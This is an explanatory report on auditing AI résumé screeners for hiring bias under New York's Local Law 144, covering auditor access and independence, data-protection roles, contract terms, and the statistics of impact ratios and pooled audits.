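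The case against the ban on guessing demographics is that the data used instead may be worse. Cen and Alur note that an employer with many applications but no demographic answers may be able to reach a statistically significant result only with synthetic data. The invented résumés or other employers' applicants that New York accepts may be less informative about the agency's 200 supervisor applicants than rough estimates of their demographics would be. People who answer a voluntary question may also differ from those who skip it, and an estimate covers both groups.

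The ban makes sense for the published ratios, because readers cannot see how wrong the labels are and the business that chose the labeling software has an interest in the result. It is harder to justify for a separate, clearly marked analysis whose error rate the auditor has measured against applicants who did answer. The FAQ does not allow such an analysis in the audit, though it does not stop the agency from running one privately. In Britain, a private analysis would still be risky, because the ICO treats deliberately inferred ethnicity as sensitive data that needs its own legal justification.

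Collecting more answers is better. The ICO suggests an optional survey after recruitment ends, when applicants have less reason to fear that their answers will count against them. The agency could explain on the form that recruiters never see the answers and that an outside auditor uses them to check for discrimination.

### From published summaries to the model's internals

An auditor with the least access has only the published summary, which is enough to check the arithmetic and see which groups the audit left out. Records from real use show selection rates at the agency's own cut-off, but they are weak evidence of what caused a gap between groups.

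Auditors need access to the software to learn how it behaves, but they often meet resistance. One auditor in *Auditing Work* called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and described having to be aggressive to get data. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors kept them from getting what they needed. Many settle for a limited connection to a vendor's database.

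Cen and Alur compare four things that a company could give an auditor access to. From the training data, an auditor may find that some groups hardly appear, but cannot establish how a particular model behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data. The training procedure shows what the developers rewarded. For example, around 2017 Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and its staff later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen that choice might have questioned it at the start. The model's design without its learned parameters shows how the parts connect, for example that a parser feeds the scoring model and a cut-off is then applied to the scores, but models with the same design can still behave differently.

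Only the trained model avoids this problem, because it is what scores people. Access to it also comes in degrees, the weakest being black-box access. Stronger forms also let the auditor see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, train it further, or see all its parameters. Cen and Alur make black-box access the minimum because it exposes no trade secrets, works before the product goes on sale, and does not need a new method every time the vendor changes its model. It cannot reveal what the developers intended, so a plaintiff claiming intentional discrimination needs emails and design documents.

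They add that the answers an auditor gets from an AI system are certain to match how it behaves in practice, whereas human recruiters who know they are being tested can hide their preferences. This holds only if the vendor connects the auditor to the version it sells, with the agency's criteria and settings, rather than to a demonstration copy.

A single query per résumé may also mislead. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, using ten identical job listings and ten identical candidates. Each candidate applied to a different listing, and then all ten applied to the same one. The researchers did this for a technologist and for a legal officer. Their report, *Humanless Resources*, found that the same CV received different scores on both platforms, and that on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between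 an interview and a rejection. CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs didn't name employers or universities.

Privacy International did not compare men with women or one race with another, so its results are evidence of unreliable scoring, not of discrimination. An auditor of the example screener must allow for the same unreliability. If the woman's résumé scores 72 on one run and 68 on the next, whether she passes the cut-off of 70 depends partly on chance, so the auditor has to score each test résumé many times before attributing a gap to a name. The researchers also could not tell from outside testing how far Talenteria relied on its own model and how far on OpenAI's.

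Real records and black-box access to the agency's own configuration are enough to find a gap and test whether the screener causes it. To locate the cause within the product, the auditor would also need the vendor's prompt. The vendor can show its prompt, but it cannot give access to the inside of the developer's model, which it only rents.

### New York's three tests of independence

DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no qualification. Under the three independence tests in the FAQ, an auditor cannot work for the vendor or the business that will use the tool, have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either business.

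The first of these tests rules out auditors who work for the employer. *Auditing Work* reports that, according to interviewees, the employer's own staff did some early audits, on the theory that a different department was independent.

The audit fee does not count as a financial interest. If it did, a vendor could not hire an auditor for its own tool, which the FAQ allows. An auditor hired this way is judging the company that pays it. If the vendor dislikes the result, it can hire someone else, and since the law requires businesses to post only the most recent audit, applicants may never learn of the earlier one. The vendor also decides which customers' data to collect and how to describe the tool.

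The pressure on the auditor grows when one audit serves many customers. If 60 employers post the same summary, the auditor knows that a bad ratio threatens the vendor's sales to all 60. Those employers rely on the auditor's judgment but did not choose the auditor, agree on the scope or see the working papers.

Many of the auditors in *Auditing Work* had existing relationships with the companies they audited, and some sold them other services. Two who help companies prepare for audits said that broader consulting paid better than helping with the audit itself. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's second test unintentionally does part of this. An auditor who helps the vendor rewrite its scoring has arguably been involved in developing the tool and could not audit it the next year, but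 one who sells staff training or legal advice would still pass. One auditor defended closer ties, saying that helping clients manage their data better made a better audit possible.

Lam and colleagues of BABL AI find it acceptable for the audited party to pay the auditor if rigorous safeguards are in place. These could include a ban on selling other services, legal liability for false assurance, standard criteria and having a government choose the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, would bar lead auditors from holding equity in the company they audit and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. Under its test, income from one client is material if that income could reasonably be seen as a threat to independence. New York has no such test, so an auditor that earned 40% of its revenue from the example vendor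 could probably still sign the vendor's audit.

Without waiting for the city, the agency can ask the auditor what share of its income comes from the vendor and what else it sells to the vendor. If the vendor arranges a shared audit, the customers can insist on approving the auditor, on a term of several years that the vendor can't cut short after a bad result, and on the auditor being paid before it delivers its findings, as in the pymetrics audit. Nobody hired Privacy International, so it had no such conflict, but it also had no records of real applicants.

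### How accountants audit an outsourced process

Financial auditors have long dealt with providers that serve many customers. A company that outsources its payroll still has to report its wage costs correctly, and its auditor has to be satisfied that the provider's figures are sound. If every customer sent its own auditor, the provider would spend much of its time answering their questions. So the provider commissions one examination, and all its customers' auditors use the resulting report.

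In the United States this is a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 report, issued under standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The international equivalent is a report under ISAE 3402, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The provider describes its system, lists the controls meant to keep the figures accurate, and states in writing that the description is fair. The auditor then gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

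If the provider uses a subcontractor, such as a data center, the report must either include the subcontractor's controls, with the auditor testing them too, or exclude them and state that nobody tested them. The report also lists controls that each customer must run itself. For example, a payroll provider pays everyone on the customer's staff list, so the customer has to remove people who leave. Otherwise, the provider will keep paying them even if its own controls work.

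The customer's auditor reads the report, checks that it covers the right period, looks into any failures and carved-out subcontractors, and tests whether the customer ran its own controls. That auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion on the customer's accounts, even when relying on the provider's auditor's work.

Much of this would suit the example chain. The vendor could commission a yearly report on the parts that every customer shares: how it tests a new prompt for bias, how it approves updates, and whether it logs the version behind each score. The developer's model would almost certainly be carved out, but agencies would at least know that no one had examined it. The list of customer controls might state that the vendor tested cut-offs from 60 to 80, that a customer using any other cut-off must test it, and that each customer must collect answers about race and sex and record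 every case in which a recruiter overrules a score. A report covering a whole period would also catch prompt changes made in March and August. The agency is itself a provider to Client A, and could commission a similar report on its own screening.

BABL AI's audits for New York already use some of this approach. Lam and colleagues check the vendor's ratio calculations. They also check whether someone at the vendor is accountable for bias, has enough influence to change the product, and has assessed the risks. The law doesn't require these extra checks.

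The analogy fails because controls can guarantee less for a screener than for payroll. A payroll formula that is right for one customer is right for the next, but a screener that has passed all the vendor's tests can still produce a selection ratio of 0.93 at one employer and 0.50 at another, because their applicants, criteria and cut-offs differ. The vendor's report can therefore support an audit of the agency's own results but cannot replace one. An accountant can also add up errors from several providers and compare the total with the company's profit. But selection ratios from successive steps multiply, so disparities can compound or cancel out, and two acceptable reports do not guarantee an acceptable process.

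Client A also has no auditor to follow up on the report. Large companies have financial auditors who must follow up on a SOC 1 report, but no law gives Client A a second auditor for hiring bias. The list of customer controls would come with the contract, and Client A might file it without acting on it. The accountants who sign SOC 1 reports hold licenses and undergo peer review, and New York requires neither of AI auditors. A SOC 1 report is also only for the provider's customers and their auditors, so the woman who applied to the agency could not read it, though she can find New York's much cruder public summary.

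### Vendors as controllers or processors

In Britain and the EU, whether a vendor may share data with an auditor, or combine it with other customers' data, depends on its role under data-protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles it only on a controller's instructions. Controllers carry most of the duties, including telling people what happens to their data, so vendors have reason to prefer to be classed as processors.

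Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited recruitment-tool vendors that had agreed to take part. It left out generative AI, so it probably saw nothing quite like the example screener. The ICO found that several vendors had wrongly labeled themselves processors, and that some had tried to pass all responsibility to recruiters through vague contracts. One had built a database of candidates from job-networking sites and data vendors before it had any clients. Its contracts named it as processor and the recruiters as controllers, but the recruiters could not have controlled how the database was built. Another vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's.

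The ICO generally considers a vendor that develops one central model from its clients' data to be a controller for that work, even if it is a processor when it scores a particular client's candidates. *AI in recruitment* (2026), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that such vendors will find it harder to shift liability by contract. The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the vendors accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

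A processor may not keep or reuse candidates' data for its own purposes, and the ICO treated one vendor as the controller when the vendor inferred candidates' traits to monitor its tool for bias. A vendor that pools several clients' results for a shared audit is therefore probably a controller for that audit and needs its own legal basis. Vendors can avoid this by giving each client a separate model that uses only that client's data, which the ICO praised as good practice. But a vendor that keeps its clients' data strictly apart cannot check whether its tool fails the same candidates at every client.

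The ICO next looked at employers. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, reports on more than 30 that talked to it voluntarily, so the evidence is thinner than an audit's. Many were probably letting software make decisions alone while believing that a person was involved. The report's chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* holds organizations responsible for the tools they use even if they did not build them. It says that many employers had asked developers about bias testing before buying and that most tools had an optional demographic question at the end. Yet according to the ICO's *Key findings*, many had not fully assessed whether their own outcomes were biased, and only a few made sure that the developer had tested for fairness.

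More regulatory scrutiny is coming. The UK's ICO has asked who counts as the controller when a business uses AI agents, as it prepares a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027 (Privacy Track, *Automated Recruitment*).

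### Contract terms for the example chain

In their guidance for employers, the lawyers James and Capper (2026), in *Algorithms in the hiring room*, advise reviewing agency terms as well as supplier terms. For the example chain that means two contracts, one between the vendor and the agency and one between the agency and each client. The first could contain terms like these:

- Data sharing: The vendor will keep every score for four years, together with the candidate number, job, date, settings, and versions of the prompt and model. It will give the agency a complete copy within ten business days of a request.
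- Audit rights: An auditor chosen by the agency may submit test résumés, as often as the audit requires, to the version and settings that the agency uses. The auditor will keep the vendor's prompt confidential but may publish all rates and ratios.
- Notice of changes: The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the prompt, the model or the scoring scale, and will keep the old version available for comparison for 90 days. It will pass on the developer's notices within five business days.
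- Duty to fix: If an audit finds a ratio below 0.80 or a statistically significant gap, the vendor will investigate and report the cause within 30 days. Whichever party controls the cause will correct it, and the agency may stop using the screener without paying until then.
- Indemnity: The vendor will cover the agency's losses from discrimination caused by the model or the prompt. The agency will cover the vendor's losses from criteria and cut-offs that the agency chose.

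The four years match California's record-keeping rule. The agency needs an explicit right to the data, not just a promise to share "the vendor's bias tests", because the May 2026 ruling in *Mobley* let Workday withhold both its own tests and its customers' records.

The notice term fills a gap in New York's law. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that parsers, algorithms and thresholds change continually, while regulations are written as if the system stays the same between yearly audits and do not specify when a change requires a new audit. The contract can set that rule, for instance by requiring a new test whenever the vendor replaces the model.

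The indemnity gives the agency limited protection. To use it, the agency has to show whether the prompt or the cut-off caused the loss, which it can't do without the logs covered by the first contract term. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the agency pays $30,000 a year, that cap might not cover the cost of defending a single lawsuit. Colorado's ban on indemnities for a party's own discrimination may limit the indemnity further.

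The contract between the agency and Client A can be shorter. Under it, Client A will report interviews and hires by the agency's candidate numbers within 30 days of filling a job. The agency will give the auditor the records for Client A's jobs on behalf of both businesses, and tell Client A the selection rates for those jobs and any change in the cut-off. If the audit finds a gap in Client A's own interviews, Client A will investigate it. The contract should also name the business that tells applicants about the software, so that neither assumes the other has done it.

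### Clients too small to negotiate

Few customers will get all of this. A vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to rewrite its template contract for an agency with 20 recruiters. The ICO found that contracts were often vendor templates that recruiters accepted when they signed up and that ran until someone ended them. Some did not specify what data the vendor would process, or how it would handle information in its models if the contract ended.

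The agency can put some protections in place without the vendor's signature. It can export its scores every week, save a dated copy of its settings, and ask applicants about race and sex on its own form. If the vendor's terms allow it, the agency can also send test résumés through its own account, as Privacy International did. Before signing, it can ask the vendor the questions that the ICO suggests for developers: which demographic groups the training data covered, whether anyone has found bias, and what fairness tests the developer ran. The ICO also recommends that vendors publish this evidence on their websites, which would answer everyone at once.

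Small customers can bargain together. Twenty agencies that use the same screener could ask for one audit, approve the auditor jointly and split the cost, and the vendor would have to negotiate only once. Client A, a warehouse operator, has a simpler option because it buys from the agency and not the vendor. Its contract can require the agency to report selection rates. The agency wants Client A's business, so it is easier to persuade than a vendor that has no contract with Client A.

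## Calculating the results for one client and for many

Once the agency's auditor has the records, the audit consists of counting and dividing. The file has one row per application, showing the client, the job, the score, whether the applicant moved forward, and the applicant's race and sex, if recorded. The results depend heavily on which rows the auditor groups together and what counts as success. The worked examples with a group X and a group Y use invented numbers.

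### From rows to ratios

For one job at one client, the auditor works through these steps:

1. Sort the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Put anyone whose race or sex is missing in a separate group and record its size.
2. Calculate each category's selection rate: the number who moved forward divided by the number who applied.
3. If the tool gives scores, find the median score and calculate each category's scoring rate: the number who scored above the median divided by the number who have a score.
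4. Calculate each category's impact ratio: its rate divided by the highest rate in the same set of categories.

In the last step, the auditor compares groups only within each of the three sets of categories. In DCWP's example of scored applicants in its rule, women have a ratio of 0.82 because the auditor compares them only with men. Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because the auditor compares them with whichever of fourteen combinations of race and sex has the highest rate. If a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

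The rule asks for the median of the "full sample" without specifying whether that includes people of unknown race or sex. In the city's example, 84 of the 168 people in known categories scored above the median, exactly half, so the city seems to have left out the 15 people whose race or sex was unknown. Ties also affect the result. If 150 of 1,000 applicants share the median score of 70, none of them counts as above it, even though all 150 would pass a cut-off of 70. Fewer than half of the sample may then count as scoring well.

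People who apply for several jobs appear in several rows. Counting applications makes sense because each one gets its own decision, but the usual significance tests assume that every row is a different person. An auditor can check how much this matters by repeating the tests with one application per person.

The example screener gives a score, and the agency uses a cutoff of 70 to pass or fail candidates, so the auditor could calculate either a scoring rate or a selection rate. DCWP describes the required calculations as a minimum, so the auditor can publish both.

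### The median is not the cut-off

Suppose 500 people in group X and 500 in group Y apply through the same screener. 260 people from group X and 240 from group Y score above the median, so the scoring rates are 52% and 48%, and the ratio of group Y's rate to group X's is 0.92. But the client takes only the top 100 scorers, of whom 65 are from group X and 35 from group Y. The selection rates are 13% and 7%, and the ratio is 0.54.

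Both ratios come from the same scores. Group X has more people at the very top, but a count of people above the median cannot show this because a score just above the median counts the same as the best score in the pool. New York's formula uses the median, which amounts to assuming that an employer moves half of its applicants forward. Gerchick and colleagues call the choice of the median unrealistic.

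Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, made a similar criticism before the city adopted the rule. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that audits these tools. The city's first draft compared the groups' average scores, and its second draft used the median instead. The researchers argue that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each reduces a distribution of scores to a single figure.

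In one constructed case, two groups have the same average and median score, 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, about 5% of the clustered group and 24% of the spread-out group score above 60, a ratio of 0.20. At a cut-off of 40, the spread-out group has the lower pass rate, and the ratio is 0.80. At the median, the ratio is 1 regardless of the spreads.

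They also analyzed real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and passed candidates at a score of 50. For each model, they compared the impact ratios at the median with those at 50, by sex and by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons. In four of them, a group fell below 0.8 on one measure but not the other. For one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off. For another, the figures were 0.88 and 0.78.

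The remaining two cases add little. In one, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.800 at the median and 0.786 at the cut-off. In the other, the ratio for Asian candidates was 0.80 at the median and 0.91 at the cut-off. Two clear cases out of 20 is modest evidence, and the paper does not test whether chance could explain them. But this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the paper predicted little difference from the median. A client that takes the top tenth of applicants has a cut-off much further from the median.

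Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements, both of which start from the impact ratio at every possible cut-off:

- average ratio = ∫ r(p) w(p) dp
- share of acceptable cut-offs = ∫ [r(p) ≥ 0.8] w(p) dp

p is the share of applicants that a cut-off rejects, from 0 to 1, and r(p) is the group's impact ratio at that cut-off. The bracket equals 1 when the ratio is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The weight w(p) reflects how likely an employer is to use each cut-off. For the model with ratios of 0.85 and 0.75, candidates of two or more races had an average ratio of 0.83, but their ratio was at least 0.8 at 65% of cut-offs.

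The paper weights all cut-offs equally, so a cut-off that rejects 2% of applicants has as much influence as one that rejects 90%. The paper acknowledges that better weights would improve the measures, and that when an employer has a known threshold, the ratio at that threshold is preferable. The agency's threshold is 70, so its auditor should use the ratio at 70. The agency's limit of ten names is also a cut-off, but the corresponding score changes with every job, so the auditor should count who made the list as well as who passed 70.

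A vendor with many customers should publish the ratio at several cut-offs, and some audits already do something similar. According to Gerchick and colleagues, a 2023 audit of HireVue's assessments, posted by the retailer Burlington, gave ratios for the top tier of candidates against everyone else, and for the top two tiers against the bottom one.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Suppose 100 applicants identify themselves as members of group Y and 40 of them move forward, a rate of 40%. Another 50 applicants skip the question. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the rate could move if those 50 people belonged to the group:

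- lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing) = 40 / 150 = 26.7%
- highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing) = 90 / 150 = 60%

They then divide both figures by the unchanged rate of the most selected group. If group X moved forward at 50%, the published ratio of 0.80 could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.20. A ratio above 1 would mean that group Y moved forward at a higher rate than group X.

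These bounds assume an extreme case, in which all 50 people belong to one group and either all or none of them moved forward. Applying the same method to group X would put the same 50 people there, and they can't be in both groups. Gerchick and colleagues agree that the assumption is unlikely to hold, but they chose it because it required the fewest guesses about who the missing people are.

They also tried assuming that the missing people divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If groups X and Y each had 100 known applicants, 25 of the 50 missing people would be in group Y, and its rate would lie between 32% and 52%. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped from 70% to 28% across the audits in their study. The assumption is also a guess, and their literature review suggested that it is unlikely to hold in practice.

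Almost any result is possible for very small groups. The city's example of scored applicants has four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median, and 15 people of unknown race or sex. The men's scoring rate could be anywhere from 16% to 95% by the method of Gerchick and colleagues.

An auditor with the agency's records can narrow the range without guessing anyone's group, because the agency knows what happened to the people who skipped the question. Gerchick and colleagues recommend calculating results for those people too. Suppose 20 of the 50 moved forward. Group Y's rate is lowest if the group includes all 30 who did not move forward and none of the 20 who did, which gives 40 / 130, or 31%. It is highest in the opposite case, at 60 / 120, or 50%. This narrows the range from 33 percentage points to 19.

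Calculating the ratio takes more care because the missing people may come from both groups. If the 20 who moved forward were all from group X and the other 30 were all from group Y, group X's rate would rise from 50% to 58%, and group Y's ratio would be 0.53. Holding group X's rate at 50% would give a lowest ratio of 0.62. Bounds that change only one group's rate can therefore understate the possible gap, even though they rest on an extreme assumption.

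### How much chance can explain

In the running example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in six. The calculation behind that figure compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (difference between the two rates) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. With p = 0.45, the denominator is 0.070, and z = 0.10 / 0.070 = 1.42. Chance alone produces a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, 5% of the time, and auditors usually call a gap that large statistically significant. When the counts are small, Fisher's exact test is safer because it works through the possible outcomes instead of using an approximation.

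A nonsignificant result does not show that the screening was fair. If the agency's true rates were 50% for men and 40% for women, a sample of 100 of each would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. To detect the gap four times in five, the auditor would need about 390 of each.

The four-fifths rule includes no allowance for chance. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* finds that the rule makes both kinds of mistake, missing a large number of real cases of discrimination and often flagging practices that do not discriminate. Both are easy to reproduce:

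- If two groups of 20 people have the same true rate of 50%, the observed ratio falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time.
- With groups of 100, that false alarm still occurs about 11% of the time.
- If the true rates are 50% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.75, samples of 100 reach 0.8 about a third of the time.

Small groups cause a further problem when they serve as the benchmark. In the city's example of scored applicants, Hispanic men and the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate, 75%. If all four of those men had scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100% and the ratio for white women would have dropped from 0.53 to about 0.40. The formula uses whichever group turns out to have the highest rate, and small groups are the most likely to have it by chance. Some auditors choose the benchmark only from groups that make up at least 2% of the data,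 which can leave a smaller group with a ratio above 1.

The 2% exclusion in New York's rule is a poor test of whether a group is large enough. Four people are 2.4% of the 168 in the city's example, so the auditor has to calculate ratios for them. In a pool of 20,000, the auditor could drop a group of 399, though that is enough people to estimate a rate to within about five percentage points. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the exclusion removed because of the groups it leaves out. By their census figures, American Indian and Pacific Islander New Yorkers make up far less than 2% of the city's population, and men and women of two or more races, counted separately, are each below 2%. A minimum number of people would be a better test than a percentage, and a pooled audit would then have to report on many groups that it can now omit.

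Larger samples are more likely to produce statistically significant differences, however small those differences are in practical terms, according to *Minuscule Shortfalls*, a blog post by DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out bias audits. The post adds that a significant result in a small sample also needs to be checked for practical importance. One way to check is to calculate the shortfall, which is the number of extra people from the group with the lower rate who would have moved forward if both groups had the same rate. In the running example, 45% of everyone moved forward, so the women's shortfall is 45 − 40 = 5.

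A confidence interval shows both the size of a gap and its uncertainty. For the 100 men and 100 women, the ratio is 0.80 and the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09, so the data fit both a serious disparity and none. For 10,000 of each with rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.90 and the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93. The auditor can then be confident that the gap is real and that the ratio is above the four-fifths threshold, and can ask whether there is a good reason for the gap.

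### When pooling reverses the result

An obvious way to get larger samples is to add several clients' data together, as New York's rule allows. In this example, the same vendor's tool screens applicants for two clients:

| | Group X moved forward | Group Y moved forward | Y's rate divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Client B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
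| Both, pooled | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.39 |

Group Y does worse than group X at each client but better when the clients' results are pooled. Under New York's formula, the pooled audit would give group Y a ratio of 1.00 and group X a ratio of 0.72.

The reversal happens because the two groups mostly applied to different clients, and one client advances a much larger share of its applicants. Client A advances 48% of its applicants and Client B 19%. Four in five members of group Y applied to Client A, while four in five members of group X applied to Client B. The pooled rates therefore mostly reflect where people applied. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

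If both clients posted the pooled audit, a reader would conclude that the tool favored group Y. If the vendor then adjusted its prompt to help group X, it would widen the real gap at both clients. The same thing can happen within one client, because the number of people who advance can differ as much between supervisor and scheduling jobs as between two clients. A separate ratio for each client is therefore not enough if the client uses the tool for several kinds of job.

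### Adding up evidence without mixing clients

The Mantel-Haenszel method, which comes from medical statistics, combines evidence from several groups of people without adding their raw numbers together. It compares applicants only with others at the same client and then adds up the differences. For the two clients in the table, it works like this:

1. At Client A, 48% of all applicants moved forward. If group membership made no difference, 48% of group Y's 400 applicants, or 192, would have moved forward. Only 180 did, a shortfall of 12.
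2. At Client B, the overall rate is 19%, so the expected number from group Y is 19. Only 15 moved forward, a shortfall of 4.
3. The total shortfall is 16.
4. For each client, the variance due to chance is (X applicants × Y applicants × people who moved forward × people who did not) / (N²(N − 1)), where N is all the client's applicants. This gives 20.0 for Client A and 12.3 for Client B.
5. The square root of the total, 32.3, is 5.7. The shortfall of 16 is 2.8 times as large, which would happen by chance about one time in 200.

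Client B's shortfall alone would arise by chance about one time in four, so an auditor who had only Client B's data could not have drawn a conclusion. The method also gives a combined ratio. For each client, multiply the number selected from group Y by the number of applicants from group X and divide by N. Then do the same with the groups exchanged, and divide the first total by the second:

(36 + 12) / (48 + 16) = 0.75

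The combined ratio matches the ratio at each client, whereas simple pooling gave 1.39.

The method is most useful when many clients are small. Suppose four clients each had the running example's result, with 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advancing. At any one client, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. In the combined data, it would occur by chance about one time in 200, and the ratio would still be 0.80.

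Combining results from many clients works well only if the disparity is similar everywhere. If one client's results favor men and another's favor women by the same amount, the shortfalls cancel and the combined ratio is close to 1. Readers also need to know which method an auditor used. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which some groups had ratios above 1, which New York's formula should not produce, and most of these resulted from how the auditor aggregated the data.

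### One bad result among ten clients

Pooling can also dilute a disparity. Suppose ten clients each have 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y. At nine of them, 50 people from each group move forward. At the tenth, 50 from group X and 30 from group Y move forward, a ratio of 0.60. In the pool, 500 of 1,000 people from group X and 480 of 1,000 from group Y move forward, a ratio of 0.96.

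The Mantel-Haenszel method doesn't help here, because it adds the tenth client's shortfall of 10 to nine zeros. The combined ratio is still 0.96, and a combined gap this large would occur by chance more than one time in three. At the tenth client alone, the gap would occur by chance about one time in 250. The auditor can find that gap only by looking at each client's result separately.

Testing every client separately produces more false alarms. If the tool treated both groups alike everywhere, ten tests at the 5% level would still flag at least one client about 40% of the time. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.5% here. The tenth client's result, at 0.4%, is just below that, so it remains significant. An auditor who finds a weaker result can note it and check whether it recurs in the next period's data.

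The tenth client benefits most from a pooled audit, because its own figures would look far worse. A vendor that wants a good published ratio also benefits from each even-handed client it adds to the pool. The pooled figure can mislead even if neither the client nor the vendor intends it to.

### When pooling is justified

Whether to pool employers' data depends on what the auditor wants to learn. Resolution Economics' *Comments on New Proposed Rules to Implement Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2023), a consulting firm's letter to the city, gives an example in which one employer supplies data from screening registered nurses, who are mostly female, and another supplies data from screening air traffic controllers, who are mostly male. A third employer, which has never used the tool, relies on the audit to hire truck drivers. The firm doubted that the audit would reveal anything about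 the selection of truck drivers, or that the third employer would know what data the audit used. It also expected the tool to use completely different algorithms for nurses and controllers.

The final rule did not resolve this, since it does not require the employers in a pool to hire for similar jobs. The federal Uniform Guidelines are stricter about evidence from elsewhere. When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from elsewhere if the same procedure was used in the same manner and in similar circumstances.

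In a shared audit, pooling clients' results is justified when the clients used the same version of the software with the same criteria and cut-off, for similar jobs and similar applicants, and when their separate results do not clearly conflict. Several warehouse operators that hire shift supervisors through the example agency could meet these conditions. Client A's supervisor jobs and Client B's scheduling jobs could not be pooled, because their criteria differ.

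The vendor has a different reason to use every client's data, since they all use the same prompt. A Mantel-Haenszel analysis that keeps each client and job separate can test whether applicants from one group tend to do worse wherever the prompt is used. A significant result would give the vendor reason to look at the prompt and the model. A reassuring result would not clear any single client, as the ten-client example shows.

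A small client's own past data is often a better supplement than other clients' data, as long as the vendor and the agency have not changed the tool since then. An employer new to the tool has no past data, and pooled data from similar employers will usually be more useful to it than test data. Resolution Economics warned that a business could construct test data that makes a biased tool look fair, for instance by giving the invented applicants a different spread of qualifications from real ones. It suggested requiring test data to include every factor the tool uses and to match external benchmarks.

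### What a shared audit should report for each client

A client that relies on a shared audit needs results for its own applicants. The auditor should give each client a separate entry, divided by job where there are enough applicants, with the following:

- the number of applications it contributed and their share of the pool
- the dates, the types of job, the software version, the criteria and the cut-off
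- the number of applicants and selections in each category, with selection rates and impact ratios at the client's own cut-off and, if there is a limit on names, for the people who made the list
- the confidence interval for each ratio and the shortfall in people
- the number of applicants of unknown race or sex, how many of them moved forward, and the range of ratios that results

For the whole pool, the auditor should report the Mantel-Haenszel ratio instead of, or alongside, the simple pooled ratio that New York requires. Beside it, the auditor should list the lowest and highest client ratios and the number of clients with a significant gap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also explain in detail how they collected, combined and filtered the data.

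Clients may object to competitors seeing their results, so the auditor can replace client names with numbers in the published version and privately tell each client its number. If a category has only four people, its row could also reveal how a particular person scored. The public version may therefore need to merge small categories, while the client and any regulator receive the full figures.

A client that supplied scores but no answers about race or sex should still have an entry. The entry would give the number of applications, all counted as unknown, and no ratio. Anyone who followed the link from that client's careers page could then see that the pooled figure came entirely from other employers' applicants.

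## Publishing the audit and checking it: New York's record

Local Law 144 requires each employer or agency that uses the tool to post a summary of the tool's latest audit on its website, but does not require a separate entry for each client in a shared audit. Three teams of researchers have studied what happened after the law took effect in July 2023, and the state's auditors have checked how the city enforced it.

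### A search of 391 employers

Few companies posted audit results at first. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

About five months into the law, Wright and colleagues ran a much larger search for *Null Compliance* (2024), in which 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students spent no more than 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any errors. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice.

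When a student visited, 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law. The students found 14 reports and 12 notices among these employers (5% and 4%), so counting employers that weren't hiring in the city doesn't explain the low totals.

The half-hour limit means the study tested what an applicant could find, since few would spend longer on one employer. It may have missed audits on obscure pages, and it would have missed notices that employers sent by email or post. The researchers also found no audits from employment agencies. This is weak evidence about agencies because the sample consisted of employers, but it means the study has no example of the summary that the staffing agency in the example chain should post.

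### Why a missing audit proves nothing

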